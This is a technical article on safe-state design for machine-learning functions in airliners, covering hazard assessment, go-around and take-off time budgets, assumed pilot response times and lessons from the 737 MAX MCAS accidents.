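# Safe-state design and pilot intervention for machine-learning functions in aircraft

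## Why an aircraft in flight has no general safe state

Safe-state design is the part of safety engineering that specifies what a machine should do when one of its functions fails. A safe state is a condition that the machine can reach and hold, in which the failed function can no longer cause a serious accident. For many machines, that condition is "off". Aircraft makers are now developing machine-learning functions, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model trained on data. Many safety arguments for these functions rely on a similar idea, that the trained part can be disconnected or a human can take over if it behaves incorrectly.

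Suppose an airliner on final approach uses a neural network to estimate the runway's position from camera images. The autopilot follows that estimate down a 3-degree path at a ground speed of 140 knots, descending at about 12.4 feet per second. At 100 feet, the estimate drifts well to the left of the real runway. If the autopilot follows it, the aircraft heads for the grass. If something disconnects the network, the aircraft is still descending, perhaps already banked, about eight seconds from the ground, and a pilot who was only watching must work out what went wrong. A go-around (full thrust and a climb away) is probably the least dangerous response, but the aircraft loses some height before it climbs, and a person or system must recognize when to start one. Once the aircraft is level at a few thousand feet, with the network off and fuel in the tanks, it is in a safe state because the landing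 function can no longer hurt anyone, but that state is not available at 100 feet.

An airliner in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping, as many other vehicles can. A train can brake while the rails hold it in line, and it is usually safe once stationary, although a burning train in a tunnel is a well-known exception. A car has to keep sensing its surroundings and steering for some seconds while it pulls over, and it is a hazard if it stops in a live lane, but it can stop. A small drone can cut its motors over empty ground, and only the drone is lost. An airliner's wings need airspeed, it can only glide down without engine thrust, and it cannot be allowed to fall as a drone can because it carries people.

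Any condition that an airliner can hold in the air therefore depends on fuel and on other functions continuing to work. Those functions change with the phase of flight. For example, if the landing network fails during cruise, the failure only needs to be recorded in the maintenance log. A designer can specify a safe state for one function in one phase, with a time limit in seconds for reaching it, but cannot specify one for the whole flight. When no safe state is available, the remaining option is the safest available action, which is the least dangerous response to the failure at that moment.

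### What a trained model is

Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA memorandum, define a machine-learnt model as a mathematical formula that results from applying learning algorithms to data. In a neural network the formula is a stack of layers, and a typical layer computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

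where $x$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W$ and $b$ are adjustable numbers (weights and biases) and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. Training searches for the weights and biases, together called $\theta$, that make the total error over a set of labelled examples small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For a landing network, $x_i$ is a picture of an approach, $y_i$ is the correct position of the four runway corners in that picture, and $L$ is the penalty for errors in the predicted positions. After training, the developer freezes the network's parameters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models frozen at the time of approval, which excludes networks that keep learning in service.

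Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for conventional avionics software, each requirement must trace to the lines of code that implement it, to the tests of that code and to the test results, as Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. This tracing also exposes code that isn't linked to any requirement. Goodloe explains the underlying logic in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. If a correct program starts where a condition $\psi$ holds, it will finish where the required result $\varphi$ holds. This approach works only if engineers can write $\varphi$ down. They can do so for "keep the aircraft inside this boundary", but nobody knows how to do it for "these pixels are the corner of a runway, in haze, at dusk", which is much of the reason for training a network.

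Even with a good $\varphi$, the weights would be hard to trace. Durand and colleagues point out that a model often has millions of weights, that different subsets matter for different inputs, and that their values come from the examples and not from physics or a requirement. This problem does not affect the whole system, though. The Daedalean / FAA report on a visual landing system, a joint project of a Swiss start-up and the US Federal Aviation Administration, separates the software or hardware that executes the network from the data requirements that shape what the network learned. Engineers can specify and verify that software or hardware in the ordinary way.

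An experiment from the same project shows how little anyone knows beforehand about the learned component. The engineers blurred one small square of the runway picture at a time and measured how far the computed aircraft position moved. On approaches to three runways, the network depended mostly on the runway's corners and lines and on the horizon, as they had hoped. At Buochs in Switzerland, however, the corners mattered less and the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft got closer to the runway. Nobody had programmed this shift, and the engineers discovered it through the experiment.

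Since the data serve as the specification, the developer has to define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the function is meant to work in and the data are meant to cover. In EASA's landing example, the main parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, with image brightness and contrast added for the network. If the domain covers only clear daylight, an airliner that meets fog has left it, and the test results no longer show that the network will work. Even inside the domain, the network is not guaranteed to work correctly.

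### How aviation grades failures

A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants. The customary grades and targets for large aeroplanes are these:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (a reference value) | D |
| Major | Clearly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | Below about 1 in 100,000 | C |
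| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | Below about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below about 1 in a billion | A |

A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that actual fatal accident rates are within one to two orders of magnitude of one per billion hours.

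The last column of the table gives a development assurance level rather than a probability. This level is the rigour that developers must apply to an item, from A (strictest) down to E (for items with no safety effect), and it is set by the worst failure condition to which the item can contribute. Levels exist because a design mistake in software, unlike wear in a bearing, is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect when a particular input triggers it. The same is true of a network's mistakes.

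For a landing display that only advises the pilot, EASA assumes failure conditions up to hazardous, and it says that coupling the display to an autopilot would require assuming more severe ones. A trained function controlling the airliner at 100 feet would therefore fall under level A or B, where EASA does not initially intend to accept trained items.

The terms "fail-passive" and "fail-operational" also describe what a system does after a failure, and both come from automatic landing systems that contain no machine learning. A fail-passive system disconnects without disturbing the flight path and leaves the pilot to fly the aircraft. Such a system commonly has two channels that compute the same command, and it disconnects when they disagree. A fail-operational system can still complete the landing after a failure, typically because a third channel or a second self-checking pair keeps working.

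At 100 feet, a fail-passive design keeps the aircraft from lurching when the function fails, but the pilot still has about eight seconds to respond. A fail-operational design would solve that problem if the remaining channel were correct, but a second copy of the same network, given the same scene, will tend to repeat the first one's mistake.

### Lost, wrong and known, wrong and unknown

A machine-learning function can fail in three ways. It can stop, for example because the camera fails or the processor resets, and the crew then knows that the guidance is gone. It can give a wrong output that is detected by the pilot or by a monitor (a separate component that checks the function in flight). Once the function is disconnected, the effect is the same as losing it, plus whatever the aircraft did before detection. It can also give a wrong output that neither the pilot nor a monitor detects.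 The autopilot then steers accurately towards the wrong place, and no alert sounds because the equipment has detected no failure.

The undetected wrong output is usually the worst of these for any guidance function, and a trained model makes it more likely. Part of the reason is in the arithmetic. The network that Valentin and colleagues built to locate runway corners divides the picture into 256 patches and gives each patch a score for each corner. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_p$ that add up to one, and the answer is the weighted average of the patch centres $c_p$:

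$$(\hat{u}, \hat{v}) = \sum_{p=1}^{256} \alpha_p c_p$$

This formula always returns a point inside the image, whatever the scores. If the network found nothing and scored every patch the same, the formula would return the exact middle of the image, which is a plausible place for a runway on a well-flown approach. The formula has no value for "no runway here", so designers must add that judgement separately. In the Daedalean system, other components provide it by attaching an uncertainty and a validity flag to each output, and they can signal that the crew should abandon the landing.

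Wrong answers can also look reasonable. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and Valentin and colleagues report that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by up to hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. On a 3-degree path, an error of 300 metres along the track moves the whole path up or down by about 52 feet. A simple check for impossible values would not catch that. Pixel errors cause smaller position errors close to the runway, where it fills more of the picture, but the aircraft then has less height in which to recover from a mistake.

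Checking that an input lies well inside the operational design domain and that several networks agree on it can still miss a failure. Valentin and colleagues describe inputs that pass both checks even though the model has not picked out the features of the runway at all. Goodloe adds that monitors are limited in principle because they need something definite to check, such as whether an aircraft has crossed a boundary. A monitor cannot directly check whether a classifier has named an object correctly, because that would require the specification that was missing in the first place. It can still compare the network's output with another source, such as satellite position or, where the airport has one, a radio landing beam.

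The ranking has exceptions. If an aircraft cannot fly without a controller, losing that controller is as deadly as a wrong command from it. A pilot who can see the runway in clear daylight also has a fair chance of noticing that the display does not match the view outside. Daedalean chose these conditions for its system.

### What happens when each function goes off

Developers are working on trained models for quite different jobs, and the effect of switching one off varies accordingly.

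Daedalean was developing a camera-based system to spot other aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, and the second Daedalean / EASA study included a separate hazard assessment for that system. Airbus equipped an airliner test aircraft with cameras and other sensors for landing guidance. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that aircraft able to land almost anywhere cannot count on navigation equipment at every airport. The network is therefore most useful at airports that have no radio beam to fall back on.

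EASA and Boeing have studied an automatic taxi system in which trained models detect the centreline and obstacles. Just after touchdown, an aircraft is on the ground but still moving too fast to have an instant safe state. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, examines a hypothetical function for this phase, in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading relative to the centreline and the autopilot steers by those estimates. For the sake of the research, the report assumes that the function is assigned assurance level A.

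The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to manoeuvre away from traffic. Its standard form uses computed look-up tables, not machine learning, but researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less memory. Goodloe treats this as one of the favourable cases because engineers already know how to build such a system conventionally and so can say what a correct answer is.

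The verdicts below are engineering judgements for an aircraft with a crew on board unless the table says otherwise. They are not regulatory ratings.

| Function | Switching it off is | What changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic detection | Harmless to degrading: the crew and conventional equipment still watch | Dangerous with nobody on board to look out |
| Landing guidance | Harmless in the cruise, degrading early in the approach | Dangerous close to the ground, above all in poor visibility |
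| Taxiing | Mostly harmless: the aircraft can stop | Dangerous on an active runway, or at speed after touchdown |
| Collision avoidance | Degrading before an encounter | Dangerous halfway through an avoiding manoeuvre |
| Emergency braking on the ground | Degrading: the crew still has the brake pedals | Dangerous if an obstacle is close and the crew has not seen it |
| Flight control | Dangerous unless another controller takes over at once | Degrading if a conventional controller is ready and the aircraft is still within its reach |

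Emergency braking differs from the other items in the list because having the system switched off is tolerable, but unwanted braking late in the take-off run could send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

Most of the milder verdicts depend on a person being there to take over the task, and EASA classifies systems by how far that is true. At Level 1 the system assists by supplying information (1A) or supporting a decision (1B), and the human carries out every action. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions while the human keeps full oversight and can override it. The division of tasks is either fixed (2A) or adjusted as the situation changes (2B). At Level 3 the system has the authority, with a human safeguarding it (3A) or with no supervision (3B). In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for automated information work with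 no direct user and no link to a decision.

The same landing network is Level 1A when it draws a runway on a display and Level 2 or higher when it feeds an autopilot. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to Level 3 operations in which the human is remote or absent. In those operations, disconnecting the system and letting the pilot land is no longer an option.

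## Finding the safest available action and the time left

Before the detailed design exists, aircraft designers draw up a functional hazard assessment, a table of what each failure would do to the aircraft. Two industry standards describe it: ARP4754B, which covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). According to the NASA paper *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, experts usually list the functions, the phases of flight in which each one applies, the ways it can fail, the effects and the means of limiting them, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. The severity ratings in the table determine the safety requirements and how rigorously engineers check them, so a mistake in the table can leave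 an aircraft unsafe even after it has passed every test.

The method suits trained models because, under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), aircraft-level failure conditions do not depend on how designers implement a function. Engineers can therefore ask what happens if a network's guidance points 50 feet to the left of the runway without knowing why the network would do that. The FAA document supports a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect in September 2024 and standardised the criteria for these assessments across an airliner's systems, including flight controls and engines.

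For a machine-learning function, the first design step is to fill in this table with two extra columns, for the safest available action and the time left:

1. State the function, including what the aircraft does with its output.
2. List the wrong outputs, counting "no output" as one of them.
3. Find the effect of each wrong output in each phase of flight.
4. Name the safest available action in each case.
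5. Calculate the time left to take it.

The FAA's guidance already comes close to requiring the extra columns. Under it, an applicant who relies on the crew to limit the effects of a failure should also examine what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

The landing network's function is better stated as "give the autopilot the runway's position from 1,000 feet until touchdown" than as "detect the runway", which is too vague to show that a wrong position moves the aircraft. The network can give no position, or repeat an old one because the picture has frozen. It can place the runway too far left or right, too near or too far away, or on a parallel taxiway. It can also give the correct position too late. Its validity flag can be wrong, so that the autopilot accepts a bad position or rejects a good one.

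Mbaye and colleagues argue that assessments of highly automated aircraft should include hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as those caused by disturbances or by the way a system interacts with its surroundings. A working camera pointed into haze fits this description.

The effect of a wrong output depends on the weather as well as the phase of flight. Under the FAA guidance, an applicant may treat the crew's ability to notice and correct a failure as an alleviating factor, and must treat some conditions, such as bad weather, as intensifying ones. The applicant only has to combine factors that could occur together. Fog degrades the camera's picture and hides the runway from the pilot at the same time, so the crew can't be relied on to catch a failure when the network is most likely to be wrong. These conditions also help define the operational design domain. Agogino and colleagues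 warn that a poor description of the operating environment at this stage can affect the data that engineers collect and therefore the model's performance.

### Time left on the landing approach

The airliner sinks at 12.4 feet per second, so it is about 16 seconds from the ground at 200 feet, 8 seconds at 100 feet and 4 seconds at 50 feet. The flare, a gentle pull-up just before touchdown, adds a few seconds to these times.

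Sideways errors have their own clock. Suppose the network's estimate drifts and the autopilot follows it onto a track 2 degrees to the left of the runway's direction. At 140 knots, or 236 feet per second, the aircraft moves sideways at

$$v_y = 236 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 8.2 \text{ feet per second}$$

A common runway width is 150 feet, which leaves 75 feet on each side of the centreline. If an aircraft starts on the centreline, its centre crosses the runway edge after about 9 seconds.

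If the main wheels are 25 feet apart, as is typical of a single-aisle airliner, the left wheels cross the runway edge after about 7.6 seconds, sooner than the aircraft's centre would. An error that begins at 100 feet and goes uncorrected therefore ends with the centre 8 or 9 feet inside the edge and the left wheels about 4 feet into the grass.

The severity of a runway excursion depends on the aircraft's speed and on what lies beside the runway, and regulators did not find it easy to rate. The certification authorities of Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada took up the question jointly in December 2017 and released the result, CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), almost seven years later.

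Errors along the direction of flight are harder to see. Pilots normally aim for a point about 1,000 feet past the start of the runway. If the network places the runway 300 metres (984 feet) too close, the autopilot flies a steady 3-degree path to the first few feet of the pavement, and any larger error makes the aircraft land short of the runway. This error can begin a minute or more before landing, which leaves the pilot plenty of time to act, but it is hard to notice because the aircraft is stable and the runway is straight ahead.

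### The go-around and its limits

The usual response to a bad approach is a go-around, which returns the aircraft to a height where it can reach a safe state. The aircraft has to fly this manoeuvre on guidance that does not use the failed network, for example by holding the runway's known heading.

A go-around loses height first, because the aircraft is still sinking when its path begins to bend upwards. If the wings supply an upward acceleration $a$, the height lost while the sink rate $v_s$ falls to zero is

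$$\Delta h = \frac{v_s^2}{2a}$$

With a gentle pull-up of one tenth of gravity (3.2 feet per second squared), the aircraft takes nearly 4 seconds to stop sinking and loses about 24 feet. Doubling the acceleration would halve both figures. The actual loss depends on the aircraft's type, weight and thrust, and a manufacturer would measure it in flight tests.

The time left for a go-around that never touches the ground is therefore shorter than the time to the ground. It ends when the path must begin to bend:

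$$t_\text{left} = \frac{h - \Delta h}{v_s}$$

The table below applies this to three heights, using the gentle pull. The last column gives the sideways drift by touchdown if a 2-degree track error begins at that height and nobody corrects it.

| Height when the error begins | Time to the ground | Time left for a go-around without touching | Uncorrected drift by touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 16 seconds | 14 seconds | 133 feet (well into the grass) |
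| 100 feet | 8 seconds | 6 seconds | 67 feet (outer wheels off the edge) |
| 50 feet | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 33 feet (on the runway, heading for the edge) |

The third column shows the total time available, from the start of the error, to notice it, decide, move the controls and wait for the aircraft's path to begin bending upward. Completing all of this in 2 seconds would be fast for a person who was only watching (the next section covers how long pilots take), and from 50 feet it would leave the wheels about a foot above the ground.

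A go-around is clearly the best choice at 200 feet, and still the best at 100 feet if it starts promptly. At around 50 feet, the best choice depends on the failure. If the network has simply stopped while the aircraft is lined up over a runway the pilot can see, landing by hand is probably safer than a go-around, in which the aircraft may touch the ground anyway while the engines are still speeding up. If the aircraft has already drifted towards the runway's edge, a go-around is probably better even if the wheels touch, because a brief touch on pavement is usually survivable and a landing on soft ground at 140 knots may not be. Once the crew has touched down and selected reverse thrust, they are committed to stopping.

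The last few seconds are difficult to design for because the safest action depends on whether the aircraft is over the runway, and the network was the source of that information. The pilot can check by looking outside in clear daylight, but in fog the system needs either a second source for the aircraft's position or a fail-operational design.

### Cruise, taxiing and the take-off roll

If a landing network fails in cruise, the safest action is to leave it off and plan a different kind of approach. The crew needs to know about the failure to do this, and under the FAA guidance, a design should give them any information they need to act, even if the failure has no effect when it happens. If nobody detects the failure until the aircraft is at 100 feet, the crew may have only a few seconds to act instead of an hour to plan.

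During taxiing, the safest action is usually to brake. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a case study of an emergency-braking system, gives figures for calculating the time left. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), it can slow down at 6 metres per second squared, and the system must detect a "no entry" sign from as far as 85 metres. Stopping takes about 20 metres, which leaves 65 metres, or 4.2 seconds, before the brakes must come on. The pilot's assumed reaction time is 3 seconds, so the system has about 1.2 seconds to recognise the sign and raise the alert. If a wet surface halved the braking, only 2.9 seconds would be left, which is less than the pilot's reaction time alone. On an active runway with another aircraft about to land, the taxiing aircraft should keep moving until it is clear of the runway instead of braking.

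On the take-off roll, the right response to a serious failure changes from stopping to continuing at a speed called V1. Before each take-off, the crew calculates V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. It is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still be sure of stopping on the runway. It is also high enough that the aircraft can continue and climb away if an engine fails. Above V1, stopping may send the aircraft off the far end of the runway at high speed, so it is almost always safer to take off and deal with the problem in the air.

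Suppose a network steers the aircraft along the centreline during take-off, V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains about 4 knots every second. If the network fails at 100 knots, the crew has about 10 seconds left to start braking. If it fails at 136 knots, they have about one second. An alert at 136 knots could prompt a pilot to brake at 144 knots, when braking is more dangerous than continuing. The FAA guidance allows designers to hold back alerts in phases such as take-off, where a crew response would be more hazardous than no response. Above V1, the safest action for this steering failure is to disconnect the network, steer by hand and continue the take-off.

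The table collects these results. The times are calculations for the stated examples, and a different aircraft or runway would change them.

| Phase | Wrong output | Safest available action | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Landing network gives no position or a false one | Leave it off and plan another kind of approach | Until the approach, often an hour or more |
| Approach, 200 feet | Runway placed too far left | Go-around | About 14 seconds |
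| Approach, 100 feet | Runway placed too far left | Go-around | About 6 seconds |
| Approach, 50 feet | No position, aircraft lined up, runway in sight | Land by hand | About 4 seconds, plus the flare |
| Approach, 50 feet | Runway placed too far left, aircraft drifting | Go-around, accepting that the wheels may touch | About 2 seconds to avoid touching |
| Just after touchdown | Steering 2 degrees off the runway's direction | Disconnect and steer by hand while braking | Under 8 seconds before the outer wheels leave the runway |
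| Taxiing at 30 knots | "No entry" sign missed | Brake, unless the aircraft is on an active runway | About 4 seconds |
| Take-off roll, 100 knots | Steering 2 degrees off the runway's direction | Steer by hand and stop | About 10 seconds until V1 for stopping, but less for the steering |
| Take-off roll, above V1 | Steering 2 degrees off the runway's direction | Steer by hand and continue the take-off | Under 8 seconds before the outer wheels leave the runway |

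### One network in three roles

The role that designers give a model can change the whole table, even if the model stays the same. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel show this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* with a hypothetical runway-sign classifier. A neural network finds airport signs in pictures from a forward-facing camera and sorts them into mandatory instructions, which have a red background, and information signs, which have a yellow one. Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text. The network located and classified more than 99% of the signs in a test set of simulated and real pictures.

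In its least critical role, the classifier only reads each sign aloud to the pilot. The pilot can still see the signs and has full control of the aircraft, so a missed or misread sign has a minor effect. Dmitriev and colleagues assign this version assurance level D.

As a safety monitor, the classifier watches for important signs such as "do not enter". It alerts the crew first and applies the brakes if they don't react. The researchers assign this version level C, the usual level for a major failure condition, although they do not name a severity. A missed sign is still tolerable because the crew is also looking, but this version can fail in a new way, by braking for a sign that does not exist. To limit the harm, the system works only while the aircraft is taxiing within a set range of speeds, and the pilot can override it or turn it off. The ordinary software that decides whether the aircraft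 is taxiing deserves as much attention as the network, because the restriction to taxiing prevents unwanted braking above V1.

In the third role, the classifier feeds an autonomous system that taxis the aircraft. The system uses the signs to locate the aircraft, without a pilot also reading them. If the classifier misreads a sign, the system could steer the aircraft onto a runway in use. The researchers call this version highly safety-critical and assign it level B or A (the usual levels for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions), depending on the category of aircraft.

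The researchers assigned these levels by reasoned judgement. They did not carry out a formal safety assessment, which a real project would have to do for its particular aircraft. The argument for the ranking is still strong, because each step removes a safeguard that could keep a wrong reading from causing an accident. The system's role also affects its design. For the safety-monitor version in *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) added a second, differently designed network and a component that blocks the output if the two networks disagree.

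### Common errors

A hazard table needs separate rows for the loss of a function and for its malfunction, because neither is always worse, though engineers often assume that loss is. An illustrative table from Durand and colleagues rates "runway not detected" as major but has no row for a runway detected in the wrong place. It does include a wrong latitude from the aircraft's positioning function, which it rates as hazardous. In their design, the network does not operate the controls directly and conventional systems check its output, which reduces the danger. A real assessment would still need the missing row, because the requirements for those checks come from it. Engineers cannot assume that malfunction is worse either, since the same table rates the loss of heading information as catastrophic. In the taxi-alert assessment that Pai uses, loss and malfunction are both minor because the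 pilot is still watching for the signs.

Another mistake is to analyse only the phases in which the function is needed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* works through the loss of an aircraft's ability to slow down on the ground, and lists the relevant phases as taxiing, landing and rejected take-off. That list is right for a loss, but the example also mentions inadvertent deceleration as a possible failure, and the list for that failure would have to include normal take-off, when no braking is wanted. An engineer who reused the first list for the second failure would miss that the safest action changes at V1 from stopping to continuing the take-off.

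The last error is to write only "disconnect" in the column for the safest action. Suppose the autopilot has followed a bad estimate into a 5-degree bank at 100 feet when a monitor disconnects it. At 140 knots, that bank turns the aircraft by about 0.7 degrees per second. If the bank holds and the pilot takes 3 seconds to respond, the aircraft turns another 2 degrees, as large as the track error in the landing calculation, and sinks 37 feet. The pilot then has about 3 seconds left to begin a go-around without touching the ground. The table entry therefore has to cover the aircraft's bank, speed and thrust at disconnection, who or what flies it next, and what happens to the flight path until they take control.

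## Deciding whether the pilot can be counted on

When a monitor disconnects the landing network at 100 feet, the rest of the landing depends on a person who until then was only watching. The pilot counts as a safeguard only if the response time is reliably shorter than the time left. The response time is a sum:

$$t_\text{response} = t_\text{detect} + t_\text{alert} + t_\text{recognise} + t_\text{decide} + t_\text{act} + t_\text{aircraft}$$

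In the landing example, the pilot or a monitor first has to detect that the network's estimate has drifted, which takes time because one bad picture could be noise. If a monitor detects the drift, an alert has to sound and the pilot has to recognise that it concerns the guidance. The pilot then has to decide whether to go around or land by hand, and move the controls and thrust levers. The aircraft takes a moment to respond before its path changes. Without a monitor, there is no alert to wait for, but detection usually takes much longer.

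Calculating only for the average pilot gives a misleading answer. Suppose a drift begins at 100 feet, where about 6 seconds are left, and half of all pilots would respond within 5 seconds. The average pilot responds in time, but if the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 27% of pilots take longer than 6 seconds. At 200 feet, with 14 seconds left, only about one pilot in 3,300 would respond too late. The standard deviation of 0.3 is an assumption for illustration. The real distribution probably has a longer tail, because a pilot who misreads the failure may never respond correctly.

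### The delays that certification assumes

Autopilots without machine learning also fail, so regulators have long had to assume how quickly pilots respond. Under the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a manufacturer introduces a failure in flight or in a simulator, identifies when a pilot would recognise it, and waits for an assumed reaction time before recovering. The wait is needed because the test pilot knows the failure is coming.

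| Phase of flight | Assumed delay from recognising the failure to starting the recovery |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

The time a pilot takes to recognise a failure is added to these delays. The FAA normally allows at least 1 second for recognition after a sudden failure. The pilot has to notice the failure from the aircraft's behaviour or an alert, because movement of the control wheel alone does not count. The delay on approach is short because the pilot is assumed to be watching the aircraft carefully and to respond quickly.

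These figures come from the circular's 2016 revision, and the edition now in force is the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*. The 3-second delay was already in the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1A* (1968). An older European text, which survives in the FAA's copy of *ACJ 25.1329* (2022), has the same figure for climb, cruise and descent. The current European rule, EASA's CS 25.1329, forbids hazardous deviations from the flight path after a malfunction. It assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time", but gives no number of seconds.

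TCAS, the standard collision avoidance system on airliners, also contains no machine learning. Its designers assume that the pilot reacts more slowly, starting to manoeuvre about 5 seconds after a first instruction to climb or descend. They assume about 2.5 seconds for a later instruction that changes the first, since the pilot is by then alert and already flying the manoeuvre.

The next table applies these assumptions to the landing network. Each total includes 1 second for the aircraft's path to start changing. For the slow drift, the pilot notices by eye when the aircraft is 25 feet off the centreline, which takes about 3 seconds at a sideways speed of 8.2 feet per second. In the last column, a monitor takes 1 second to detect the failure and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, as for a first TCAS instruction.

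| Height when the failure begins | Time left | Sudden failure, FAA delays | Slow drift, FAA delays | Monitor alert, 5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 14 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 100 feet | 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 50 feet | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 7 seconds |

The pilot is in time at 200 feet under every assumption but has no margin at 50 feet under any of them. At 100 feet, a pilot who is following the approach closely is in time, but one who has to work out what an unexpected alert means is a second late. The 2.5-second delay, which fits a pilot who already suspects the guidance, reduces the total to 4.5 seconds, and that pilot is also in time.

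The slow-drift column is generous because it assumes the pilot can see the runway. For slow failures, the FAA bases recognition on the instruments. A deviation of one dot on the radio landing beam display is a reasonable threshold in shifting winds, and half a dot or less may be enough in smooth air. These values suit vertical errors better than sideways ones. At the start of the runway, one dot sideways typically corresponds to about 175 feet, so an aircraft drifting sideways at 8.2 feet per second takes nearly 11 seconds to move half a dot, but only 8 seconds to reach the ground from a height of 100 feet.

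Without a radio beam, the network may drive the deviation needle on the pilot's display. The needle then stays centred while the aircraft drifts off course, because the autopilot is accurately following the network's wrong estimate. The pilot can use the needle to catch the network's mistakes only if a different source drives it.

Manufacturers use these tests to set a minimum use height, the lowest height at which the autopilot may stay engaged on an approach. For this purpose, the FAA accepts a recovery with up to about half a g of extra pull, five times the pull-up in the go-around calculation. A pull that hard would raise the time left at 50 feet from 2 seconds to about 3.6. It would also use up nearly all the lift an airliner has in reserve at approach speed, so a pilot who pulled slightly too hard could stall the wings.

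### Two 737 MAX accidents and Air France 447

All of these figures assume that the pilot recognises the failure and responds correctly. Boeing made the same assumption about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX, which used no machine learning. During manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down if either of two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later.

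In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which relied on preliminary accident reports, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this function. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major, two grades below catastrophic. In doing so, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, immediately trim against the extra force on the controls, and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

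Three crews experienced the failure in service. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The crew countered several nose-down movements, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When they reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so they disconnected it again, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, and landed safely.

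The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew used the trim switches to fully counter all but the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the matching sensor on the other side. They discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed brief electric trim inputs, so the motor had probably been reconnected. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

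The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed on all three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". One crew landed safely, so recovery was possible, but that doesn't show that a safety assessment can count on pilots to recover.

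When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the right speed for the right length of time, but they didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker (a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall) and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the test pilots, the accident crews therefore had to find the important problem among several alerts.

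The same mistake would be easy to make with a landing network. A test that only feeds the autopilot a false runway position would leave out the other effects of whatever caused the error. If ice on the camera window caused it, the crew might also see a heating fault, lose part of the display and hear an automatic disconnection, all within a few seconds. The simulation should start with the ice so that the crew has to deal with all of these effects.

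The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it reassess the 737 MAX and other airliners with all the accompanying alerts taken into account, develop proper methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and require systems that show crews which action matters most when several alerts occur together.

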